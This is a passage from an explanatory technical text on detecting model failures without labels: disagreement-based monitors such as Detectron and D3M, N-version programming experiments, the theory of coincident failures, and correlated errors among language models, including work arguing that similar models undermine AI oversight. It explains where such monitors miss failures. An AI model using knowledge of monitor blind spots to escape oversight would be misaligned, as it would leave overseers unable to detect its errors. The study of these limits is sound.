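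Suppose some pairs of models agree on 80% of familiar inputs and 60% of new ones, while other pairs agree on 90% and 75%. Each extra point of agreement on familiar inputs then goes with 1.5 extra points on new ones. The method applies the same linear relationship to accuracy, so for a model that is 86% accurate on familiar inputs, it predicts an accuracy of $60+1.5\times6=69\%$ on new ones. The published version first transforms the percentages to make the relationship closer to linear.

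Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, tested this and nine other ways of predicting accuracy without labels, on 29 shifted datasets with 1,444 trained models. For each dataset they computed the rank correlation between predicted and true accuracy. A value of 1 means that a method put the models in exactly the right order from worst to best, and −1 means exactly the reverse. These are some of the results for agreement-on-the-line:

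| New data | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 (newly collected pictures) | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10-C (artificially damaged pictures) | 0.991 |
| ObjectNet (objects seen from unusual views) | 0.973 |
| NICO++ (changed backgrounds and settings) | 0.932 |
| Waterbirds (water birds on land) | 0.473 |
| ImageNet-A (pictures chosen for being difficult) | 0.197 |
| CelebA (blond men, rare in training) | 0.162 |
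| CheXpert (chest X-rays of ill women) | −0.530 |
| Camelyon17 (tissue slides from another hospital) | −0.637 |

Agreement-on-the-line had a correlation above 0.7 on 20 of the 29 datasets, more than any other method, but a method that uses only each model's own confidence reached that level on 19. Earlier studies had mostly tested such methods on artificially corrupted images, where many of them do well.

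Where the method fails matters more here than its average result. Waterbirds resembles the example of the cow on the beach. Its training pictures mostly show water birds against water and land birds against land, and the test includes water birds on land. In CelebA, most blond people in the training pictures are women. On these datasets the models learn a strong shortcut and are often confidently wrong together. To check this explanation, Yu and colleagues predicted accuracy separately for each class of another dataset, PACS. This also divides the data into groups but creates no strong shortcut, and agreement-on-the-line worked well for most classes. Results on NICO++ show that a change of background alone does not defeat the method, which has trouble when the background predicted the label in training.

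On Camelyon17, a dataset of lymph node slides that may show cancer, the correlation was negative, so models that the method ranked highly tended to be worse. A hospital that used agreement to choose among models could have picked a bad one. Rank correlation also measures only the order of the models, so even a correlation of 1 would not guarantee that any single model's predicted accuracy was close to its true accuracy.

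### Training models to disagree

Ordinary ensembles are not trained to disagree, so a small one may contain no network that uses the animal. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2023) introduces Detectron, a method that searches for such a network. It tests whether new networks can learn to contradict the deployed model on a batch of new inputs while still labelling the old data correctly. This should be difficult if the old data determine the labels of the new inputs.

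It works in four steps:

1. Take a small batch of unlabelled new inputs and record the deployed model's label for each.
2. Starting from the deployed model, train another network to label the training data correctly and, as far as possible, to give the new inputs different labels from the recorded ones.
3. Set aside the new inputs on which the two now differ, and train another network on those that remain. Repeat with up to five networks. The disagreement rate is the share of the batch on which at least one of them differs from the deployed model.
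4. Do the same 100 times with equally large batches of familiar inputs that the model has not seen before. If the rate for the new batch is higher than 95% of the rates for the familiar ones, raise an alarm.

The training loss in the second step needs some care. For familiar examples it is the usual $-\log p_{\text{true}}$. For a new input that the deployed model $f$ labels $f(x)$, with $C$ classes in all, it is

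$$-\frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{k\neq f(x)}\log p_k$$

This is smallest when the probability is spread evenly over all the other labels. Each new input also gets a weight of only $1/(n+1)$, where $n$ is the size of the batch. With 20 new inputs, each has a weight of 1/21, so contradicting the deployed model on all 20 of them counts for slightly less than labelling one familiar example correctly. Giving up accuracy on familiar data therefore brings little benefit in training.

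Ginsberg and colleagues tested Detectron on three shifts known to be harmful. They ran a heart-disease model on patients from other hospitals, a CIFAR-10 model on CIFAR-10.1 images, and a cancer detector on Camelyon17 tissue slides from a new hospital. At a 5% false-alarm rate and with ten inputs per batch, Detectron flagged 24% of the heart-patient batches, 37% of the CIFAR-10.1 batches and 97% of the tissue-slide batches. With 50 inputs per batch, it flagged 82%, 83% and 96%, respectively.

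The benefit of the search is clearest on the tissue slides. The disagreement rate of an ordinary deep ensemble flagged only 13% of batches of 50 slides, even though the new staining and imaging lowered accuracy. The ensemble's entropy flagged 82%, so on real data too, label disagreement alone could be a much weaker signal than entropy. Detectron also has a version that uses entropy, which did at least as well in most tests and flagged all batches of 50 heart patients.

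Detectron's success on Camelyon17 is consistent with the negative correlation in the benchmark by Yu and colleagues. Detectron only had to detect whether something had changed, which is easier than the benchmark's task of predicting which of many models would perform best under the change.

An alarm does not prove that the deployed model is wrong, either. Suppose the deployed model is the animal model, which labels every beach cow correctly. Another network could fit all the old photographs by their background and label the beach cows "camel", so Detectron would raise an alarm about a model that works. The alarm shows that the old data do not determine the new labels. Ginsberg and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on such alarms. They describe a model trained only on pictures of light-skinned celebrities that set one off as soon as it received pictures of other people. An operator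 could respond by withholding a useful model from those people.

The opposite failure can also occur when the networks are so flexible that they can contradict the deployed model even on familiar inputs, so the new batch no longer stands out. Training for too long has this effect, and by the end the disagreement rate is close to 100% for both familiar and new batches. Detectron is also inconvenient to run, because every check requires the original training data and several rounds of training.

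### Monitoring without the training data

Hospitals are often not allowed to keep sending patients' records to wherever a model is in use. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025), which shares an author with the Detectron paper, therefore introduces D3M, a method that needs neither the training data nor further training once the model is running. D3M has three stages.

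The engineers train a classifier whose last layer returns a bell-shaped probability distribution for each logit, instead of a single value, on every input. The classifier's official label is the one with the highest probability after averaging over these distributions.

To record disagreement on known data, the method takes a batch of familiar inputs held back from training. For each input, it draws 5,000 sets of logits, turns each set into probabilities and samples a label from them. This gives 5,000 alternative labellings of the batch. The method keeps only the highest rate at which any of these differs from the official labels, then repeats the process with other familiar batches until it has 1,000 such maximums.

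When a batch of new inputs arrives, the monitor computes its maximum disagreement rate in the same way and raises an alarm if that rate reaches a chosen quantile of the recorded maximums. Suppose the monitor uses the 90% quantile, and 900 of the 1,000 recorded maximums are below 0.45. A new batch with a maximum of 0.60 would then set off the alarm. At this quantile, about one familiar batch in ten should cause a false alarm.

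The next table compares the share of harmful batches that each method flagged. The column for ordinary ensembles uses their disagreement rate.

| Data | Batch size | Ordinary ensemble | Detectron | D3M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 10 | 2% | 24% | 38% |
| | 20 | 0% | 57% | 25% |
| | 50 | 32% | 82% | 69% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 10 | 23% | 37% | 40% |
| | 20 | 40% | 54% | 45% |
| | 50 | 74% | 83% | 74% |
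| Camelyon17 | 10 | 10% | 97% | 89% |
| | 20 | 11% | 100% | 93% |
| | 50 | 13% | 96% | 99% |

D3M appears to perform about as well as Detectron, but the comparison favours D3M. Its figures allow a false-alarm rate of 10%, while those for the other two methods allow only 5%. Nguyen and colleagues also counted only training runs in which false alarms on familiar data stayed below 10%, and kept training until they had ten such runs. They chose D3M's settings partly by how well it detected the shifts used in the test, which an operator could not do for a shift that hasn't happened yet. Results varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points for batches of 50 heart patients. Detection improved with larger batches, and D3M flagged at least 99% of batches of 200 inputs on all three datasets.

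A monitor should also raise no alarm when the data change but the model still works. Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M for this on stored records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals, using a model that predicts whether a patient will die within 14 days. They trained the model on older records and applied it to each half-year from 2018 to 2021. Its performance hardly changed over this period, which included the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, and D3M raised few alarms. They then trained a model only on patients aged 18 to 52 and gradually mixed in patients over 85, among whom deaths were almost ten times as common. Performance fell, and D3M detected the change about as well as the best competing methods. The first experiment was a realistic test of false alarms, but the second was an easy test of detection, since few hospitals would unknowingly apply a model trained on younger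 adults to patients over 85. No hospital relied on the alarms during the study.

### What the alarm assumes

Nguyen and colleagues also give mathematical guarantees for an ideal version of D3M with two classes. This version considers every rule in the model family that is about as accurate as the deployed model on the old data, and looks for the one that disagrees most with the deployed model on the new data. The rules it considers form a relaxed version space, which allows some errors on the old data.

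The guarantees assume that the correct label for a given input never changes. If doctors start to diagnose sepsis by a new definition, a model's error rate can rise while its inputs, and therefore all the disagreement rates, stay the same. The guarantees also assume that the true rule belongs to the model family. If it does, the true rule disagrees with the deployed model more often when that model's error rate rises. The monitor can still miss the failure if some other rule already disagrees just as much on familiar data, because the maximum disagreement rate then does not rise and the alarm is little better than chance. A more accurate deployed model makes this less likely, because fewer competing rules then qualify.

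The reverse inference, from more disagreement to more errors, has weaker support. The paper gives a condition under which it would hold. Let $\kappa$ be the largest difference between the old and new data in the probability of any set of inputs, and let $\epsilon$ be a small error rate. The condition is that disagreement between the deployed model and another rule rises by at least $2(\kappa+\epsilon)$. But the inputs on which two fixed rules disagree are themselves a set of inputs, so their probability can rise by at most $\kappa$, and no real shift can meet the condition. The animal model on the beach shows why no general guarantee of this kind is possible, since its disagreement with the background model rises from 0 to 100% while it makes no errors.

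For the same reason, the theorem guarantees few false alarms only on harmless shifts where no eligible rule disagrees more with the deployed model than before. Nguyen and colleagues point out that for very flexible families of models, most shifts don't meet this condition. The quiet years in the hospital records are therefore better evidence that D3M can tolerate harmless change than the theorem is.

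The working version of D3M also takes all 5,000 of its labellings from one network and varies only the last layer. It is therefore less of a comparison between separate models than its name, Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring, suggests. On their own, the labellings mostly agreed with the official labels, which is why Nguyen and colleagues added the random choice of labels. This produces disagreement whenever the network is unsure, so D3M partly measures ordinary uncertainty. If the earlier layers keep only information about the ground in each photograph, all 5,000 labellings depend on the ground, and a batch of cows on beaches can look as familiar as a batch of camels.

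## Why do separately trained models make the same mistakes?

Comparing models exposes only the errors they don't share. Software engineers faced this limit long before anyone compared deep networks. In N-version programming, which Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis introduced in 1977, several teams write the same program from one specification without communicating. The versions then run on the same inputs, and a separate program compares their outputs. Railway signals around Gothenburg, Sweden, for example, turned red if two such programs disagreed.

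The engineers hoped that separate teams would make different mistakes. If two versions each fail independently on one input in a thousand, both fail on only one input in a million.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a large statistical test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to check 15 conditions on simulated radar data, most of them geometric, and decide whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and accepted a program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on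 a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average program failed on 0.07% of the inputs. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million inputs. They did so on 1,255, and on two inputs eight programs failed at once. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, too large to be due to chance. A common teacher does not explain it either, because the shared faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed by then all involved programs from both universities.

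One of these faults was in a test for whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of the two cases. The mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and all 37 were on inputs where the first program also failed. But programs also failed together because of seemingly unrelated faults in different parts of the code. Often the only connection between these faults was that the same difficult input triggered them.

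The result started a bitter dispute. Avizienis and three of his former students objected that the programs had been developed casually and tested too little, and that stricter experiments at UCLA had given different results. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that their programs were far more reliable than those in an earlier UCLA experiment, which had failed on 27% of its test inputs, though those inputs may have been harder. The later UCLA study that the critics relied on had counted identical faults in six programs and had not published a test of whether failures coincided. This is Knight and Leveson's account of the dispute. However, a NASA-led group that included one of the critics, John Kelly, collected the same kind of data from 20 other programs and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

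In *Modelling software design diversity* (2001), Littlewood, Popov and Strigini report that majority voting among three programs from Knight and Leveson's experiment was on average about ten times as reliable as a single program. Knight and Leveson had not claimed that extra versions were useless.

Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students. The experiment used 23 language models and three programming languages, and 48 programs passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Many of the shared failures came from parts of the specification that were especially hard or ambiguous.

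### Why difficult inputs are enough

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why keeping teams apart does not make their programs fail independently. They treated writing a program as a random draw from all the programs a team might write. The chance that a program drawn this way fails on input $x$ is $t(x)$. For neural networks, each draw is a training run, as in Madani and colleagues' analysis of disagreement.

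Two separately drawn programs both fail on $x$ with probability $t(x)^2$. Averaged over all inputs, this gives

$$P(\text{both fail}) = \mathbb{E}[t^2] = \bigl(\mathbb{E}[t]\bigr)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(t)$$

If two programs failed independently, the probability that both fail on a random input would be the square of the mean failure probability. The actual probability is higher by the variance of the failure probability across inputs, which is positive unless every input is equally difficult. So when some inputs are harder than others, the two programs fail together more often than independence predicts, even though neither team knows anything about the other's work.

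Suppose $t$ is 0.01 on 90% of inputs and 0.41 on the other 10%. The average error rate is $0.9\times0.01+0.1\times0.41$, or 5%. Independent failures would coincide on $0.05^2$, or 0.25%, of inputs. The actual figure is

$$0.9\times0.01^2 + 0.1\times0.41^2 = 1.69\%$$

which is almost seven times as high. If one program has failed, there is an 82% chance that the input was one of the difficult ones, so the chance that the other has failed too rises from 5% to 34%.

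Adding programs reduces joint failures less than it would if the programs failed independently. Five programs would all fail together on 0.12% of inputs, rather than 0.00003%. If some inputs would make every program that the teams could write fail ($t=1$), the joint failure rate cannot fall below the share of such inputs, however many programs are added.

Many methods that estimate accuracy without labels make a weaker assumption, error independence, under which the members' mistakes are independent of one another once the true label is fixed. Eckhardt and Lee's argument applies to this assumption too. Suppose the numbers above describe only photographs of cows, 90% on grass and 10% on sand. The photographs all have the label "cow" but still differ in difficulty, so the members' errors coincide more often than they would if they were independent.

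### Different methods can do better

Two teams might also work in deliberately different ways, for example with different programming languages or testing methods. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the theory to this case in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*. If methods A and B have difficulties $t_A$ and $t_B$, then

$$P(\text{both fail}) = \mathbb{E}[t_A]\,\mathbb{E}[t_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(t_A,t_B)$$

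Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. Programs written by different methods can therefore fail together less often than independent ones, if the inputs that are difficult for one method tend to be easy for the other. Suppose that each method again has a difficulty of 0.41 on a tenth of the inputs and 0.01 on the rest:

| Inputs that are difficult for B | Both fail |
|---|---|
| The same tenth as for A | 1.69% |
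| A tenth chosen at random | 0.25% |
| A tenth that A finds easy | 0.09% |

A model that recognizes cows by the ground they stand on fails on cows on sand, while one that uses the animal itself might fail on cows half hidden by bushes. Few photographs would cause both models to fail.

Littlewood and colleagues warn against assuming a negative covariance in a real application. Their one negative example comes from a rather contrived comparison, and the correlation was positive in the data from Knight and Leveson's experiment. A different method helps only if it is also reasonably accurate. If method B failed on a random 40% of inputs, its failures would be independent of A's, but the two would fail together on 2% of inputs, more than the 1.69% for two programs written with method A.

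### What neural networks have in common

A deep ensemble is closer to Eckhardt and Lee's case than to Littlewood and Miller's, because all its members are trained by the same method with different random seeds. Variation in difficulty across inputs would be enough to make the members' errors overlap. Neural networks also have more in common than two teams of programmers do, which can bring $t(x)$ close to one on some inputs.

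Separately trained models often learn from the same data, including its gaps and mistakes. If annotators labelled young camels as cows, every network that learned these labels well would repeat the error. Buying models from different companies may not solve the problem. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that companies train on overlapping public data, build on common base models and test against common benchmarks, so a different brand name is weak evidence that two models are independent.

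Engineers also reuse pretrained components, commonly an encoder, which is a large network that turns a picture into a list of numbers. They then train their own small classifier on these lists. If the encoder turns pictures of a cow on sand and a camel on sand into almost the same list, nearly every classifier built on it will give both pictures the same label.

Even without a common component, separate training runs tend to settle on whichever feature is easiest to learn, because a new random seed changes the starting weights but not which feature is easiest. A patch of sand is probably easier to recognise than the shape of a camel. Once a network has learned to use the ground, also learning the animal's shape reduces the loss very little, because the loss flattens out as the margin grows. If the ground alone gives a margin of 4, the slope of the loss is 28 times smaller than at a margin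 of zero.

### Members that share weights

Training and storing many full networks is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to let members share most of their weights. In BatchEnsemble, all members use the same weight matrix $W$ in each layer, and member $i$ rescales its rows and columns with two short lists of numbers, $r_i$ and $s_i$:

$$W_i = W \circ r_i s_i^{\top}$$

where $\circ$ multiplies the matrices entry by entry. For a layer with a million weights in a square matrix, each extra member costs only 2,000 numbers.

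*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, 2026) compared BatchEnsemble with a deep ensemble, Monte Carlo dropout and a single network. All used ResNet-18 and were trained on CIFAR-10. Divergence again means the extra uncertainty that arises when members assign different probabilities.

| Method | Accuracy, ordinary pictures | Accuracy, badly corrupted pictures | Divergence, ordinary | Divergence, corrupted | Divergence, house numbers |
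|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 94.1% | 55.8% | – | – | – |
| BatchEnsemble | 93.8% | 54.7% | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.010 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 93.6% | 57.8% | 0.022 | 0.088 | 0.122 |
| Deep ensemble | 95.2% | 57.5% | 0.037 | 0.176 | 0.277 |

BatchEnsemble was about as accurate as a single network, and its members hardly differed even on house numbers, which fit none of the classes. In a smaller test on handwritten digits, four members almost always gave the same label, whether the digits were ordinary, distorted or replaced by something else. An operator looking for disagreement in such an ensemble would mostly be comparing a network with itself. The original work on BatchEnsemble reported better results with larger networks and longer training, and Zamyatin and colleagues caution that their experiments were small.

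Members that share only a frozen encoder, one whose weights no longer change, have more freedom to differ. Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, trained three networks on top of such an encoder to predict what happens when a simulated robot pushes a block. The networks output numbers rather than labels, so disagreement here means the spread of their predictions. When the floor became slippery, the error in the block's predicted position rose to 2.79 times its usual size, while disagreement fell to 0.77 times its usual level. An alarm with a 5% false-alarm rate went off in only 2% of the slippery runs. A change of lighting, which did not affect the physics, raised disagreement more than any change in friction did.

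The encoder's output contained signs of the slippery floor, so the fault lay in the three predictors, which had not learned to use them. Each used the block's position but not its response to earlier pushes. Khan and Šiljak therefore expect that adding more members of the same design would not help. This was one simulated task with three lightly trained members, but the original, fully trained predictor had the same flaw.

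### How often language models give the same wrong answer

The largest studies of shared errors concern language models, because public leaderboards hold hundreds of models' answers to the same multiple-choice questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 models and measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. If models chose at random among the wrong options of a question with $k$ options, this would happen with probability $1/(k-1)$.

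| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models can make the same mistake more often than uniform random choice would predict, even if they choose independently, because some wrong options are chosen more often than others. If 70%, 20% and 10% of the models that err choose each of three wrong options, two such models choosing independently will pick the same one 54% of the time ($0.7^2+0.2^2+0.1^2$). The 60% agreement rate therefore doesn't prove that the models copied one another or had a common origin.

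Models agreed more often on wrong answers if they came from the same company, shared an architecture, or were more accurate. Kim and colleagues' statistical fit to the HELM data implies that two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would agree about 74% of the time when both are wrong. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

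Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for chance in another way. Their measure, CAPA, compares how often two models agree on all questions with how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree. If the models have accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$ and every question has $k$ options, the expected agreement is

$$c_{\text{exp}} = a_1a_2 + \frac{(1-a_1)(1-a_2)}{k-1}$$

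and the score is

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement. Two models that are 80% accurate on four-option questions should agree on 65% of them by chance. If they agree on 75%, $\kappa$ is 0.28. The full version uses the probabilities that models give to each option, so that a narrow preference counts for less than a firm one.

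Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. $\kappa$ was higher among more accurate models. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so the difficulty of the questions that good models still get wrong did not seem to explain the trend.

Models can have a positive $\kappa$ without a common origin, however, because the chance correction treats all questions as equally difficult. In the worked example for Eckhardt and Lee's theory, two separately developed programs each have an error rate of 5% and fail together 1.69% of the time. They would score 0.30 on two-option questions. Mistakes in the answer key could also contribute to the trend with accuracy. If the key is wrong, good models will agree on the right answer, and both studies will count their agreement as a shared error.

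### Does it help to mix model families?

Later work has tested whether models of different origin share fewer errors. For two models with error rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, Gorbett and colleagues write the share of inputs on which both are wrong as

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors. They trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of 15 language models to judge whether claims were true. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families instead of the same one lowered $\rho$ from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The formula shows why the benefit is small. If both error rates are 10%, the same drop in correlation lowers joint errors from 4.2% to 3.3%, still far above the 1% for independent errors.

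Other studies also find limited gains. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested programs that 12 language models wrote for 224 problems. Using different models reduced shared failures the most, changing the programming language helped moderately, and changing the prompt made almost no difference. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), models in ensembles selected for diversity gave the same wrong answer slightly less often than models in equally capable ensembles, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

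Models in a large ensemble can disagree usefully even when most of their errors overlap. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Yet at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. Comparing all 15 would therefore reveal a disagreement wherever any of them erred, except perhaps on the remaining 1.6%.

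Estimates based on pairs of models can understate how often every model in a large ensemble fails at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) examined 67 models on 330 mathematics problems and found 17, or 5.2%, that every model got wrong. A statistical model fitted to how often pairs failed together predicted only 2.6%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be from 3% to 8%, and a problem with a faulty reference answer would also look like one that every model got wrong.

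## When models disagree, which one is wrong?

When one model labels the cow on the beach "cow" and another labels it "camel", the disagreement alone doesn't show which model is wrong, because an operator would see the same one-to-one split if the models swapped answers. Their confidence scores may not help either, since both can be 98%. To choose between the models, the operator needs further evidence, such as a third model's answer, an estimate of each model's accuracy, or a fact about the photograph.

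### A third vote

Three models choosing between two classes always produce a majority. In the 18th century, the Marquis de Condorcet worked out when the majority of a jury is likely to be right, and his reasoning also applies to classifiers. Corrada-Emmanuel (2023), in *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data*, gives two rough conditions: the models must make independent errors, and each must be right more than half the time on each class.

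If these conditions hold, larger juries are more accurate. When each member is right 70% of the time, a majority vote among three members is right 78% of the time, and among 11 members, 92%. When each member is right only 40% of the time, going from three members to 11 lowers the majority's accuracy from 35% to 25%.

Now take three models with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%. The vote is wrong when at least two of them are wrong. If their errors are independent, this happens with probability

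$$0.1\times0.2\times0.7+0.1\times0.8\times0.3+0.9\times0.2\times0.3+0.1\times0.2\times0.3=0.098$$

So the vote errs on 9.8% of inputs, hardly better than model 1 alone, which errs on 10%.

If their errors were independent, models 2 and 3 would both be wrong on 6% of inputs. Suppose they are both wrong on 15% instead, perhaps because both rely on the ground, while model 1's errors remain independent of theirs. Each model is as accurate as before, but the vote is now wrong on all of that 15%. It is also wrong on another 2%, where model 1 and exactly one of the others err, for a total of 17%. The operator would do better to use model 1 alone, but might not suspect this, because all three models now agree on 60% of inputs, up from 51%.

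### More accurate overall, or right on this input?

An operator who asks which model is wrong may want to know which one is less accurate overall, or which one mislabelled a particular photograph. From the models' overall accuracies, the operator can only estimate how likely each one is to have mislabelled that photograph. The table shows how often the three models split in each way and how often the majority is right in each case.

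| Outcome | Independent errors: share of inputs | Majority right | Shared errors: share of inputs | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All agree | 51% | 99% | 60% | 98% |
| Model 1 outvoted | 11% | 51% | 20% | 33% |
| Model 2 outvoted | 15% | 84% | 6% | 75% |
| Model 3 outvoted | 23% | 94% | 14% | 96% |

When models 2 and 3 outvote model 1, both sides are equally likely to be right if errors are independent. If models 2 and 3 share errors as described, the operator should side with model 1.

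A weighted vote accounts for each model's accuracy. If errors are independent and symmetric and the two classes are equally common, the best weight for a model with accuracy $a$ is $\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$. The weights in the example are 2.20, 1.39 and 0.85, so models 2 and 3 together just outweigh model 1. If model 3's accuracy were 65%, its weight would fall to 0.62 and model 1 would outweigh them.

Even a vote weighted by overall accuracy can favour the wrong model on the inputs that matter. Suppose cows on sand make up 1% of an operator's photographs. A background model could mislabel all of them and still be 99% accurate overall. An animal model might recognise every cow on sand but be only 95% accurate overall, because it often mislabels cows half hidden by bushes. The weighted vote would follow the background model and return "camel" for every cow on sand.

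### Estimating accuracy without labels

To weight the models' votes, the operator needs to know how accurate each model is on the new inputs, but usually has no labels for them. In 1979 Philip Dawid and Allan Skene proposed a way to estimate accuracy without labels for doctors who assess the same patients. Applied to classifiers, their procedure starts with provisional labels, for example from a majority vote. It estimates each model's error rates by comparing its answers with those labels, then uses the error rates to compute how likely each label is to be correct. It repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

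In the example with independent errors, comparing the models with the majority vote gives estimated accuracies of 89%, 85% and 77%. Later rounds give more weight to model 1 and can bring the estimates closer to the true values of 90%, 80% and 70%. But Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger point out in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (2014) that the procedure guarantees only a local maximum. No small change to the final estimates would make them fit the votes better, but a very different set of estimates might.

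In the simplest case, we can calculate the accuracies directly. Assume that the two classes are equally common and that each model is equally accurate on both. Write +1 for "cow" and −1 for "camel", and let $y$ be the true label and $f_i$ the label from model $i$. The product $f_iy$ is +1 when the model is right and −1 when it is wrong, so its average is

$$b_i=2a_i-1$$

where $a_i$ is the model's accuracy. This number is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for one that guesses.

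The product $f_if_j$ is +1 when models $i$ and $j$ agree and −1 when they disagree. Its average, $c_{ij}$, is therefore the agreement rate minus the disagreement rate, which the operator can count without labels. Since $y^2=1$,

$$c_{ij}=\mathbb{E}[f_if_j]=\mathbb{E}[(f_iy)(f_jy)]=b_ib_j$$

The last step assumes error independence. Three models give three such equations, which we can solve for each $b_i$:

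$$b_1=\sqrt{\frac{c_{12}\,c_{13}}{c_{23}}}$$

In the example, models 1 and 2 agree on 74% of inputs, models 1 and 3 on 66%, and models 2 and 3 on 62%. This gives $c_{12}=0.48$, $c_{13}=0.32$ and $c_{23}=0.24$. The formula then gives $b_1=0.8$, which corresponds to model 1's correct accuracy of 90%. The same calculation recovers 80% for model 2 and 70% for model 3.

Fabio Parisi and colleagues developed a method for classes that are not equally common. It uses balanced accuracy $\pi_i$, the average of a model's accuracy on each of the two classes. If $h$ is the difference between the shares of the two classes, the covariance between two models' labels is

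$$r_{ij}=(1-h^2)(2\pi_i-1)(2\pi_j-1)$$

The factor $1-h^2$ is the same for every pair, so the operator can rank the models without knowing it, but needs $h$ to estimate their accuracies. If 90% of the photographs show cows, $h$ is 0.8, and an operator who assumed the classes were equally common would estimate a balanced accuracy of 74% for a model whose true balanced accuracy is 90%.

Jaffe and colleagues estimate $h$ from how the labels of three models vary together, and then estimate each model's accuracy on each class. The errors in these estimates are inversely proportional to the square root of the number of inputs, so halving them takes four times as many inputs. In one test, ten classifiers learned to tell gamma rays from background signals, each from its own 200 labelled examples. Votes weighted by the estimated accuracies were better than a plain majority vote and about 2% more accurate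 than votes weighted by Parisi's method. With more than two classes, the approach can estimate how often a model recognises each class, but not which classes it confuses.

### When the estimates go wrong

The calculation treats agreement as evidence of accuracy, so models that share errors look more accurate than they are. If models 2 and 3 are both wrong on 15% of inputs, they agree on 80%, and $c_{23}$ rises from 0.24 to 0.6. The estimated accuracies become 75%, 97% and 82%, which look plausible but rank model 1, the best of the three, last.

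Comparing each model with the majority vote would give similar estimates of 80%, 94% and 86%. Corrada-Emmanuel warns that this method always produces plausible accuracies, however badly its assumptions fail. The square-root formula can produce impossible accuracies, which prove that some assumption is false. For example, if models 2 and 3 were wrong together on 17.5% of inputs, $c_{23}$ would be 0.7 and model 2's estimated accuracy would be 101%. But that estimate exceeds 100% only if the two models share errors on more than 16.7% of inputs. Shared errors cannot exceed 20%, model 2's total error rate, so most levels of overlap would go unnoticed.

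Weak models also make the accuracy estimates unreliable. If models 2 and 3 are each 55% accurate and err independently, they agree on 50.5% of inputs. If they happened to agree on 51% instead, model 1's estimated accuracy would drop from 90% to 78%. With a few hundred inputs, chance could easily change the agreement rate by much more than that half a percentage point.

Platanios and colleagues tested the assumption of independence in 2014 on NELL, a system that sorts noun phrases into categories such as "river" and "beverage". They used three classifiers, which relied respectively on the adjectives, verbs and phrases that appear with a noun phrase on web pages. The error rates estimated under this assumption were wrong by an average of 2.82 percentage points, and some were impossible. Although NELL's designers had worked hard to make its classifiers err independently, pairs of them erred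 together roughly nine times as often as independent classifiers would.

Platanios and colleagues therefore developed a method that allows for shared errors. With two classes, the rate at which two models disagree equals the sum of their error rates minus twice the rate at which both are wrong, so many combinations of error rates fit the data. The method chooses the combination in which the errors are closest to independent. With four classifiers, the average mistake in the estimated error rates fell to 0.49 points. The improvement may be smaller than it seems, because when Platanios and colleagues repeated the NELL experiment in 2017, the same method was off by 2.60 points.

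This method would not correct the estimates for the three models in the example. Accuracies of 75%, 97% and 82% fit the observed agreement rates if the models' errors are independent, so the method would produce the same estimates.

### Testing for shared errors

With three models, there are three agreement rates and three unknown accuracies, so a wrong solution can fit perfectly. A fourth model raises the number of pairs to six, which makes it possible to test for independence. If $c_{ij}=b_ib_j$ for every pair, then

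$$c_{12}c_{34}=c_{13}c_{24}=c_{14}c_{23}$$

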